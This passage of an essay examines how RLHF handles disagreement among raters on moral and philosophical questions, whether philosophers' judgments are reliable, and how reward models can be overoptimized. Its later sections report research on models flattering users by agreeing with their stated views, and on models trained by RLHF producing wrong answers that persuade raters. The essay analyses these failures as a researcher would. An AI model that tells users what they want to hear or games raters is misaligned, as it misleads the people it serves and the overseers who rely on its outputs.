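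The right-hand column of the table shows the problem with setting $\beta$ to 1. A model that initially gives the consequentialist answer 10 percent of the time gives it only 14 percent of the time after this training, although 60 percent of raters prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme version of this "preference collapse": if the reference policy favors one answer strongly enough, the raters' preferences have almost no effect. The paper reports finding this in experiments with two small language models. A lower $\beta$ preserves less of the earlier model's bias but exaggerates the size of the majority among raters.

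These formulas describe the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Sharpening can also be useful. If 60 percent of raters prefer an answer because the other 40 percent misread it, a model that gives the majority's answer nearly every time removes an error, much as low-temperature sampling removed the blunders of weak chess players. Slocum and colleagues offer this as one reason quality fell when they restored too much diversity. But the reward gap is 0.41 whether the 40 percent misread the answer or reject it on Kantian grounds, so the gap can't be used to distinguish errors from philosophical disagreement.

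### When only style earns a reward

Suppose that raters divide evenly between the consequentialist and Kantian conclusions, but 70 percent prefer a confident style to a tentative one. If the effects of conclusion and style on the reward add up, the choice of conclusion makes no difference, because ln(0.5/0.5) is zero. A confident answer gets a reward ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than a tentative one.

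If the model starts with a 25 percent chance of giving each answer, it is confident 70 percent of the time at a $\beta$ of 1 and about 99.98 percent of the time at 0.1. Its conclusions are still split evenly, so thousands of ratings on a moral question have trained it to sound sure of whichever answer it gives without teaching it anything about the question.

The model's answers can also shift towards a conclusion that no rater preferred. Suppose the model starts out giving consequentialist and Kantian answers equally often, but 60 percent of the consequentialist answers are confident and only 30 percent of the Kantian ones are, perhaps because the consequentialists in its training data wrote more bluntly. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, nearly all the tentative answers disappear, and two-thirds of the remaining answers are consequentialist. A developer looking only at the trained model might think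 the raters had favoured consequentialism.

Reward models favour confidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on questions with known answers, and all of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Researchers could tell this preference was a bias because they knew the correct answers. On a conceptual question they could still measure the preference, but they couldn't tell how much confidence an answer deserved.

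### Hidden context and the Borda count

The reward gap preserves the raters' split when there are only two answers, but not when there are three or more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this through what it calls "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's moral outlook, mood or reading of the instructions. A reward model receives only a question and an answer, so it has to give the Kantian answer one score, even though Kantians and consequentialists would score it differently.

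Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores rank answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. The Borda count of an answer is its average probability of being preferred to the other answers:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

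One consequence is that an answer's score depends on what else was in the pool. Return to the 60/40 split and add a third answer, a muddled version of the Kantian one. Everyone agrees that it is worse than the original, but the Kantians still prefer it to the consequentialist answer. The shares of raters who prefer each answer are now:

| Answer | Over the consequentialist one | Over the good Kantian one | Over the muddled Kantian one | Average |
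|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Good Kantian | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Muddled Kantian | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The good Kantian answer now has the highest average, although no rater has changed their mind. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures gives the Kantian answer a reward about 0.31 above the consequentialist one. That difference implies that 58 percent of raters prefer the Kantian answer, when only 40 percent do. If the model started out equally likely to give each answer and was trained with a $\beta$ of 0.1, it would give the good Kantian answer about 95 percent of the time, so adding one bad essay to the comparisons has reversed which answer it favors. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a fix from 2025, which reweights the Bradley-Terry loss so that near-duplicate answers don't distort the ranking.

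Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college application assistant used mostly by people with high incomes. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This slightly improves the answers for most users and badly harms the rest. The paper proves that no method could always avoid this using comparisons alone, because they don't contain enough information to recover people's average satisfaction. It also points out that raters can gain under a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. A consequentialist who wanted to win the contest in the table could claim to prefer the muddled Kantian essay to the good one.

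According to the paper, if hidden context affects every answer in the same way, as random slips of attention do, the scores rank the answers in the same order as average satisfaction would. Moral outlook raises a person's ratings of some answers and lowers their ratings of others, so this result doesn't apply to it.

### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of rewards instead of one. In the simpler version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

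$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single 60/40 split can't reveal the spread, since a small difference in means with little spread predicts the same split as a large difference with a lot of spread. The information has to come from other comparisons. A divisive essay beats a poor answer less reliably than an inoffensive essay does, because some raters dislike it even more than the poor answer.

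To test this, they used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The reward model had no labels showing which standard applied. With the mean-and-spread version, the answers themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in reward for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77 percent for the harmlessness ratings alone, but only 53 percent for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the method had detected the mix of standards without labels.

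A developer can then penalise divisive answers by scoring every answer near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. Another version of the distributional method, scored in this cautious way, did so 13 percent of the time and lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. This is a good trade-off if the disagreement is about instructions for making a weapon. In moral philosophy, the same rule would reward answers that offend nobody and give a bold argument for an unpopular conclusion a low score, however good it was.

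### How often raters disagree, and why

Splits like these are common. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had compared the same answers to everyday requests. Raters preferred opposite answers on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, later found that the two screened experts who rated each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, a figure that apparently includes cases where only one of them called a tie.

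Zhang, Wang and colleagues also classified samples of the disagreements by cause. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100 percent.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

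The remaining causes mostly concerned whether and how a model should refuse a request. So in most disagreements neither rater was mistaken, and much of the disagreement was about presentation. The example with the confident style is therefore fairly realistic, although people may judge philosophy differently from responses to requests for recipes and gift ideas.

Raters agree even less on tasks closer to philosophy. In a study reported in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two raters agreed in only 56 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices. Raters would agree that often if every pair of arguments split them about 67/33.

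Ratings of whole conversations may contain little information about ethics. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two models at once and compare them. Participants declared a tie on overall quality 10 percent of the time, but on "trust, ethics and safety" 65 percent of the time. They chose their own topics, so many of the conversations probably raised no ethical question. Still, a reward model trained on overall preferences would mostly learn about things other than ethics. In the study, age affected people's rankings more than ethnicity or politics did. One model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, so a developer who hires mostly young raters will train a different assistant from one who hires mostly older raters.

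People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68 percent of 75 cases. Suppose, as a rough model, that each person has a settled preference but picks the wrong side by accident one time in five. They would then agree with themselves 68 percent of the time, and an observed split of 60/40 would mean that their settled preferences were split 67/33. But many of the participants may have had no settled preference.

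Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think that ratings often don't reflect genuine preferences. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated from 1 to 100, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated twice. In about 20 percent of the pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases chosen because the ratings conflicted even though the text was identical. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had put one together on the spot in 14. Only one case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled attitude. These are their own interpretations of a small sample.

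Such noise doesn't always average out. In their second dataset, raters judged how harmful various prompts were, and the less consistent raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. A rater who is asked for the first time whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient is also likely to form a view while answering, so the result could depend on which considerations the two essays happen to mention first.

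### What reward models do with a split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models score two answers closer together when raters disagree about which is better. One model, trained to predict the majority's scores on a five-point scale, separated the answers by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on the better one and 1.22 where they diverged. Where most raters called the answers a tie, the gap was still 0.86. In theory, the gap should be zero when raters are evenly divided. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't fix this, as a small gap between rewards was no better than chance at identifying the pairs that divided raters most sharply.

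This limits the first worked example, where a reward model sees enough ratings of one pair to learn how raters split on it. In practice a pair gets a handful of ratings, often only one, and the reward model has to generalise from other questions. The researchers' own distributional reward models did better, scoring between 0.58 and 0.65 on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. The improvement is real but small, and a developer relying on these models would miss many disagreements.

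Raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries which of several answers they preferred, some of which reflected traditional or secular values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the answers that 21 language models gave in English matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from one model in the ordinary way, the set included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent. Models trained on the more varied sets learned to express whichever values the researchers chose to reward, while those trained on ordinary sets barely changed.

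A developer who collects ratings on free will could easily run into the same problem. If a post-trained model defends compatibilism nearly every time, most pairs will consist of two compatibilist essays, and raters will choose the better-written one. A rater who believes that nobody has free will can't express that view by choosing between two such essays.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest repair changes how much training exaggerates the split among raters. Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning divides the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety, with weight $\alpha$, and one that keeps the model near its reference policy, with weight $\beta$. If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer, its probability becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at 1, $p$ is no longer raised to a high power, and a small $\beta$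 reduces the influence of the reference policy. If a model initially gives the consequentialist answer 10 percent of the time and 60 percent of raters prefer it, an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 raise its probability to 55 percent. In experiments, though, the method worked best between this setting and ordinary RLHF, so its users would have to accept some exaggeration of the majority's preference.

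Others train several reward models. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm to sort the preferences into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains the language model to maximize the reward of whichever group it serves worst. This protects minorities but ignores how large each group is. If the reward models for consequentialists and Kantians each give 1 to their own group's answer and 0 to the other, the worst-off group does best when the language model gives each answer half the time, whether the raters split 60/40 or 99/1.

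*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a weighted set of reward models. For any two answers, the total weight of the models that prefer one should match the share of raters who prefer it. In the doctor example, models with a total weight of 0.6 would favour the consequentialist answer and the rest the Kantian one. The method doesn't sort raters into groups, since raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A developer can train a separate language model on each reward model and then sample among the language models in proportion to the weights, let users choose one, or present all their answers together. The paper proves that a fairly small set is enough for a good approximation, and in its experiments such sets matched raters' splits better than any single reward model could.

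Of these methods, this one represents the split among raters most faithfully, but only for one pair of answers at a time. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the consequentialist answer about lying and 60 percent prefer an essay defending meat-eating. From those two figures alone, we can't tell whether 20 percent of raters hold both views, or 60 percent, or something in between. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the true mixture without raters' identities. A set of reward models could therefore match every split while combining opinions in ways that no actual person does, as Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers did. Halpern and colleagues also show how to drop reward models that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping most of the accuracy. This is a sensible precaution against extreme views, but it could also remove a correct view that almost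 nobody holds.

Other proposals replace the Borda count with a better voting rule. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that add up weighted features of an answer and showed that the Bradley-Terry method fails basic requirements of voting theory. One is Pareto optimality, which requires the final ranking to place one answer above another if every rater prefers it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the counterexample uses two answers with almost identical features, which the fitted model ranks in the wrong order. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates such requirements less often.

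Nash learning from human feedback does not use rewards. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares it with RLHF by how far average satisfaction can fall below the best achievable level in the worst case. The paper describes RLHF as serving a "mythical user" whose tastes best fit everyone's votes. Nash learning has the best guarantee possible when each rater makes only one comparison, and RLHF can do far worse. Nash learning would also handle the muddled Kantian essay, because the consequentialist answer beats both of the others 60/40. But without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, it would give the consequentialist answer every time, leaving out the 40 percent of raters who voted against it.

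Developers can also train a model to present several views in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this by rewarding answers that cover the perspectives people gave in a reference set. "Overton" refers to the range of opinions a society accepts at a given time. For philosophical questions, this seems the most useful remedy for readers, who would see both the consequentialist and the Kantian case in one reply. But such an answer doesn't show how many people hold each view, and the reward depends on who supplied the reference set. A view outside the accepted range might be missing, as the case against slavery would have been in many societies.

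A model can also cover several views without handling a conflict between them well. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) found that two leading models readily adapted to different users but seldom pointed out a conflict of values or responded to one by constructively revising a claim. The study was small, and its three coders faced a related difficulty, because people may disagree about whether a model changed its position on principle or gave in.

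### The same votes for different reasons

The same votes in the doctor example could arise in different ways. The consequentialist essay might be better argued, and 60 percent of raters might notice. Or it might rest on an equivocation between what a patient wants to hear and what is good for the patient, which only the 40 percent who prefer the Kantian essay notice. All of these methods would train the same model in both cases because the votes are identical. A method can preserve the split, give both sides equal time, or favor the majority, but it can't determine from the votes which essay has the better argument.

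Knowing the raters' reasons might help. Zhang, Milli and colleagues published a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons, 44 percent of which include the rater's explanation of the choice. An explanation such as "the second essay changes the meaning of 'good' halfway through" could distinguish the two versions of the example, though someone would still have to decide whether the complaint was correct.

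Some votes do contain evidence about the quality of an argument. When consequentialists and Kantians all prefer the good Kantian essay to the muddled one, their opinions about lying can't easily explain the preference, because both essays reach the same conclusion. The raters may share a taste in prose, but they may also share an ability to recognise a bad argument. A developer could use their agreement to decide which Kantian essay to reward, but not to judge whether that essay is better argued than the consequentialist one.

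## Whether raters can tell good philosophy from convincing philosophy

Raters who all prefer one Kantian essay to another may be responding to its argument, or they may all be fooled by the same trick. A developer who wants to train on their votes needs some reason to think their preferences are related to the quality of the philosophy. Professional philosophers are the obvious people to ask, and experimenters have spent years testing whether philosophers' judgments are any more reliable than other people's.

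### What trustworthy intuition requires

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to map their disagreements about intuitive judgment and found few, though Kahneman was known for showing how it goes wrong and Klein had studied fire commanders whose snap decisions were usually good. Their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in a situation matches a pattern in memory and the memory supplies the answer. This only works if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and feedback.

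Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them closely found that they were using a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature. The nurses learned whether they had been right from the test results and the infant's later condition. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

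Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and so confirmed his hunches.

Philosophy might meet the first condition, since a feeling that something is wrong with an argument may often be a response to a real equivocation. The second is the bigger problem. A philosopher who judges that a character in a thought experiment lacks knowledge gets no independent check on that judgment, only the reactions of colleagues, most of whom learned from the same cases. If teachers treat an unusual verdict as a sign that the student has missed the point, and such students either change their minds or leave, the profession will end up agreeing whether or not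 the shared verdict is true.

*Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (Gonnerman, Buckner and Weinberg, 2010) examines the "expertise defence", the claim that biases found in ordinary people's intuitions don't matter because trained philosophers have better intuitions. It considers whether training might give philosophers better concepts, a command of established theories, or practical skill with hypothetical cases, and finds no good reason in any of these to accept the claim. *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath, 2022) argues that philosophical training is nothing like that of a future chess master, who studies thousands of positions and is told promptly and reliably by stronger players or computers how to play each one.

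Some philosophers reject the comparison. Andow (2015) argues in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* that philosophers do get sufficient feedback about the quality of their intuitions. Bach denies in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status* that findings about financial advisers and clinical psychiatrists carry over to philosophers. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on whether criticism from colleagues counts as feedback. It should count for something, because a colleague can point out that a verdict contradicts another one or rests on a misreading of the case. But colleagues can't correct an error they share.

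Philosophers also can't rely on how sure they feel. Kahneman and Klein found that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill, and that confidence often depends on how coherent the available information is rather than on how good it is. A competent essay presents its considerations coherently, so a rater may finish it feeling sure of a conclusion that rests on one bad premise.

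### Order and framing among philosophers

A direct way to test raters without an answer key is to vary something that shouldn't matter and see whether their judgments change. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) did this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by varying the order in which people read pairs of moral scenarios. Philosophers' judgments shifted about as much as those of other academics and of non-academics.

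Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a second experiment to address the obvious objection that the philosophers hadn't been trying hard enough or weren't expert in the right area. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The experiment used the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the Push case, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker into the boxcar's path. In the Drop case, someone pulls a lever that drops the hiker into its path through a trapdoor. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

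Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Push and Drop moved less, by 0.18 and 0.31. The order therefore changed how many people thought the two cases morally equivalent, which is the very question philosophers use these cases to investigate:

| Share rating the two cases the same | Switch first | Switch second |
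|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists look worse than their colleagues, but there were only 99 of them in this comparison and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The experiment shows fairly well that philosophers as a whole had no large advantage over non-philosophers. In one analysis, the order effect was slightly smaller for philosophers, but that difference wasn't significant either.

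Framing had a bigger effect. Participants chose between a safe programme, which would certainly save a quarter of 800 people from a disease, and a risky one with a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. (Some saw a similar case about a nuclear meltdown.) Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky programme when the first case they saw described how many people would die, compared with 32 percent when it described the same outcomes by how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 percent.

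Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long as the others, or more, but the effects were no smaller. The effects also did not differ detectably for participants who were familiar with the problems, claimed expertise on them, or had already held a stable opinion about them.

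A model trained on these philosophers' choices could be even more strongly biased by the wording than they were. The Bradley-Terry reward for the risky answer would be 1.32 higher than for the safe one when the wording was about deaths, and 0.75 lower when it was about survivors. If the model started out undecided and was trained with a $\beta$ of 0.1, it would recommend the risky programme practically every time with the wording about deaths, but only about once in 1,900 answers with the wording about survivors.

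Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue against one explanation on which the philosophers' switch could be rational. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "600 people will die" means at least 600, the descriptions aren't equivalent. But this reading should have produced the same pattern in the second case each person saw, since the wording was the same. Instead, the answers there moved toward those given under the opposite frame. People who know this literature should also have realised that the numbers were exact. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open that some other rational explanation exists.

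Their evidence about general principles is weaker. In 2012, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect) after seeing Switch before Push, but only 46 percent did after the reverse order. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, so the effect had disappeared. However, philosophers who had seen Push were now more likely than those who had seen Drop to say that harming someone face to face is worse than harming them impersonally, and less likely to say it is better. Non-philosophers showed no detectable shift. If that result holds up, philosophical training may make people better at finding a principle to fit a judgment they have just made.

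Later experiments gave more mixed results. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on ethicists and laypeople, including a case in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to recommend diverting the shark when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, but the wording had no significant effect on the ethicists. The disease framing did affect the ethicists, and the difference between the groups across all five scenarios wasn't significant. Horvath and Wiegmann treated the five effects as separate questions, but one of the two conceded in the discussion below their summary that the shark result would not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

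Later work has cast doubt on some earlier evidence against philosophers' judgment. One team reported that philosophers judged an act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it or watching it, and that the smell of disinfectant affected their moral judgments. Horvath and Wiegmann's larger study did not find the first effect, and Horvath says that findings of the second kind have generally failed to hold up.

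All of these tests measure immunity to bias. Philosophers might be as biased as everyone else and still be far better judges, as chess masters are in chess. Horvath calculates that an ordinary club player beats an international master in about 0.6 percent of games. But nobody has found a comparable gap in philosophy. In one study he describes, 84 percent of philosophers of language and 77 percent of laypeople gave the same answer about a famous case on what names refer to, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another, epistemologists on average judged that a person looking at one real object among fakes did have knowledge, which is what laypeople thought and the opposite of what textbooks say. A small gap doesn't prove that the experts lack skill, since both groups could be right, but it gives a developer little reason to pay for experts' verdicts.

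### Skill with arguments

Philosophers' expertise may lie in how they use and assess intuitive verdicts about cases, rather than in the verdicts themselves. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, holds that philosophers are skilled at using and assessing thought experiments while building a theory. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (Egler and Ross, 2018) quotes Jennifer Nado's similar view that philosophers are experts in criticising intuitive verdicts and, where appropriate, rejecting them or explaining them away. Even Gonnerman and colleagues distinguish skill at assessing arguments from skill at judging cases, and mainly doubt that philosophers have the second.

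There is some evidence that people trained in philosophy reason better than others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence, and another study in which philosophers did better on simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. Neither shows that training in philosophy was the cause. People who reason well may be more likely to study philosophy, and in another study a 40-hour course in formal logic didn't improve undergraduates' performance on a standard reasoning puzzle.

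Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen go further, arguing from close readings of well-known papers that philosophers give arguments for their verdicts about cases and don't rest them on intuition at all. Horvath defends this view and adds that philosophers should argue for their verdicts even when the intuitions are strong, because other people can inspect an argument. On this account, the experiments tested something philosophers hardly rely on.

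This helps a developer, who would be asking philosophers to assess essays rather than report their gut reactions to trolley cases. But raters must still decide whether an argument's premises are plausible, and at some point they will have no further argument to consult. If the order of two examples can change whether an ethicist thinks pushing and switching are morally equivalent, it can presumably also change how convincing the ethicist finds an essay that assumes they are.

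Egler and Ross think the question is too coarse, because different intuitions come from different mental processes with different weaknesses. Judgments about what someone knows probably draw on our ordinary ability to work out what other people are thinking, and suffer from a tendency to credit others with information that only we have. Judgments about pushing people off bridges involve emotion. A philosopher could have learned to guard against one weakness but not the other, so researchers would have to check expertise task by task. For training, this would mean testing raters on the kind of judgment they will make, rather than relying on their doctorates.

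This problem remains even if the moral questions have no correct answers. When a reader suggested that intuitions only reveal our own commitments, one of the researchers behind the shark experiment replied that biases would then hide those commitments from us. A developer who wants the philosophy that people would endorse on reflection has the same problem as one who wants the truth, because hardly anyone would endorse changing their mind about a disease programme when the wording changes from how many people will be "saved" to how many will "die".

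### What happens when a model aims at the raters

A somewhat unreliable judge can still be useful. If a magazine editor with mediocre taste picks one of ten submissions, it will probably be better than a random pick. Training is a much harsher test of the judge because it searches an enormous number of possible outputs for those that score highest. The judge's errors in an output's favour raise its score as much as quality does.

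Imagine that a rater's score for an essay is the sum of two things, its quality $Q$ and an extra persuasiveness $E$ that has nothing to do with merit:

$$S = Q + E$$

Let quality have a standard deviation of 1 and extra persuasiveness a standard deviation of 2, both normally distributed. A model writes 100 essays and keeps the one with the highest score. On average this essay's score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected gain in quality is

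$$2.5 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q, S)}{\mathrm{SD}(S)}$$

The answer depends heavily on whether good essays also tend to be the less persuasive ones:

| Correlation between quality and extra persuasiveness | Gain in score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | +1.1 |
| −0.3 | 4.9 | +0.5 |
| −0.6 | 4.0 | −0.3 |

In the first row, selection picks a better essay, but the rater thinks the improvement is five times as large as it is. In the last row, the winning essay is worse than an average one, but the rater still gives it a much higher score. Negative correlations are easy to imagine in philosophy. Raising the strongest objection, admitting that you can't fully answer it, and narrowing the conclusion usually makes an essay better but less convincing.

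Optimising against an imperfect reward model tends to help at first and do harm only later. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Both scores rose at first, but with more optimisation the stand-in's score began to fall while the smaller model's kept rising. They could detect the decline only because they had the stand-in's score, and a developer training on philosophers' ratings has no equivalent to check against.

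### Plausibility as a target and as a test

When a commenter suggested, possibly as a joke, that developers can luckily train AI systems to give answers that sound plausible to humans, Wei Dai objected to this sort of training. Dai argued that people who start out confused about philosophy can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take. Analytic philosophy, continental philosophy and the various non-Western traditions have all satisfied intelligent people who thought about them for a lifetime. At most one of a set of incompatible views can be true, so training AI systems to give answers people find plausible could lead to any of several views, with little reason to expect the true one.

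The argument needs only some real conflicts that reflection hasn't removed, and those are easy to find within analytic philosophy alone. So it can still work even if these traditions mostly ask different questions, and even if each has part of the truth where they do conflict. But it doesn't show that plausibility carries no information. Slavery once seemed defensible to many philosophers and no longer does, and most people would call that a correction rather than a change of fashion.

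Wei Dai's alternative is to train a model without aiming directly at plausibility, to have an independent reason to think it will be philosophically competent, and to use plausibility only to check for errors. Training for plausibility can make this check useless. Suppose that people, after careful thought, find 90 percent of sound philosophical conclusions plausible and 30 percent of unsound ones. If a model's conclusion had an even chance of being sound, passing the check raises that chance to 75 percent. But if training has taught the model to make unsound conclusions pass as often as sound ones, passing is no evidence of soundness, and the chance stays at 50 percent.

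The independent reason has to be strong. If there was only a 10 percent chance of a sound conclusion beforehand, passing raises it to just 25 percent. A developer who responds to each failure by adjusting the training until the model passes also ends up training for plausibility, though more slowly.

The other commenter doubted that any method really avoids selecting for what people find plausible. Imitating human philosophers partly does so, because people write down what they find plausible. Training on questions where humans are confident, in the hope that the skill carries over to other questions, still relies on plausibility for the easy questions. Even consistency checks amount to a particular idea of what is plausible. People thinking alone also select for plausibility, since they keep the ideas that seem good to them.

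This last comparison contains the best answer to Wei Dai. When someone thinks alone, the mind that comes up with ideas is no cleverer than the mind that judges them. The commenter suggested that keeping the two evenly matched would solve some of the central problems. But this answer is limited, because when a model is trained against human raters, only the model improves, so the two don't stay evenly matched.

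One idea from their exchange was to avoid ratings by training a model in an environment where good philosophy helps it achieve something else, and rewarding it for that achievement. Neither knew what such an environment would look like. Wei Dai found the idea interesting and suggested trying many environments, if this could be done safely, to see which produced anything resembling philosophy.

### Agreeing with whoever is asking

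A simple way to seem plausible to people is to tell them what they already think, which researchers call sycophancy. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the first large tests of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), taking some of the questions from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. They had a model write short biographies of imaginary users who gave their opinion on a question, then put each biography before the question and recorded which answer the models chose. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user on the philosophy questions more than 90 percent of the time.

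Models tended to agree with users even without RLHF, probably because people online often talk to others who agree with them, and a base model imitates this. RLHF left the tendency about as strong, and the reward models gave agreement a higher score. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found one reason in the human ratings, where matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred.

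Newer models are still subject to the same incentive. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had been holding sycophancy in check. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, so training on their ratings would make models more sycophantic.

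Perez and colleagues tested for sycophancy on philosophy questions without an answer key. If a model answers that compatibilism is true when the user is a compatibilist and false when the user is a libertarian, at least one of the answers is wrong. This makes sycophancy one of the easier failures to detect in philosophy, and to train against, since a developer can penalise a model for changing its answer when only the user's biography changes. But a model that gives everyone the same answer may have learned it because most raters find it convincing.

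### Wrong answers that persuade

A model can also win raters over by constructing bad arguments more skillfully. The evidence for this comes from tasks whose answers could be checked. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used questions about long passages, which had a recorded correct option, and programming problems, which had software tests. They trained models with RLHF and then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right.

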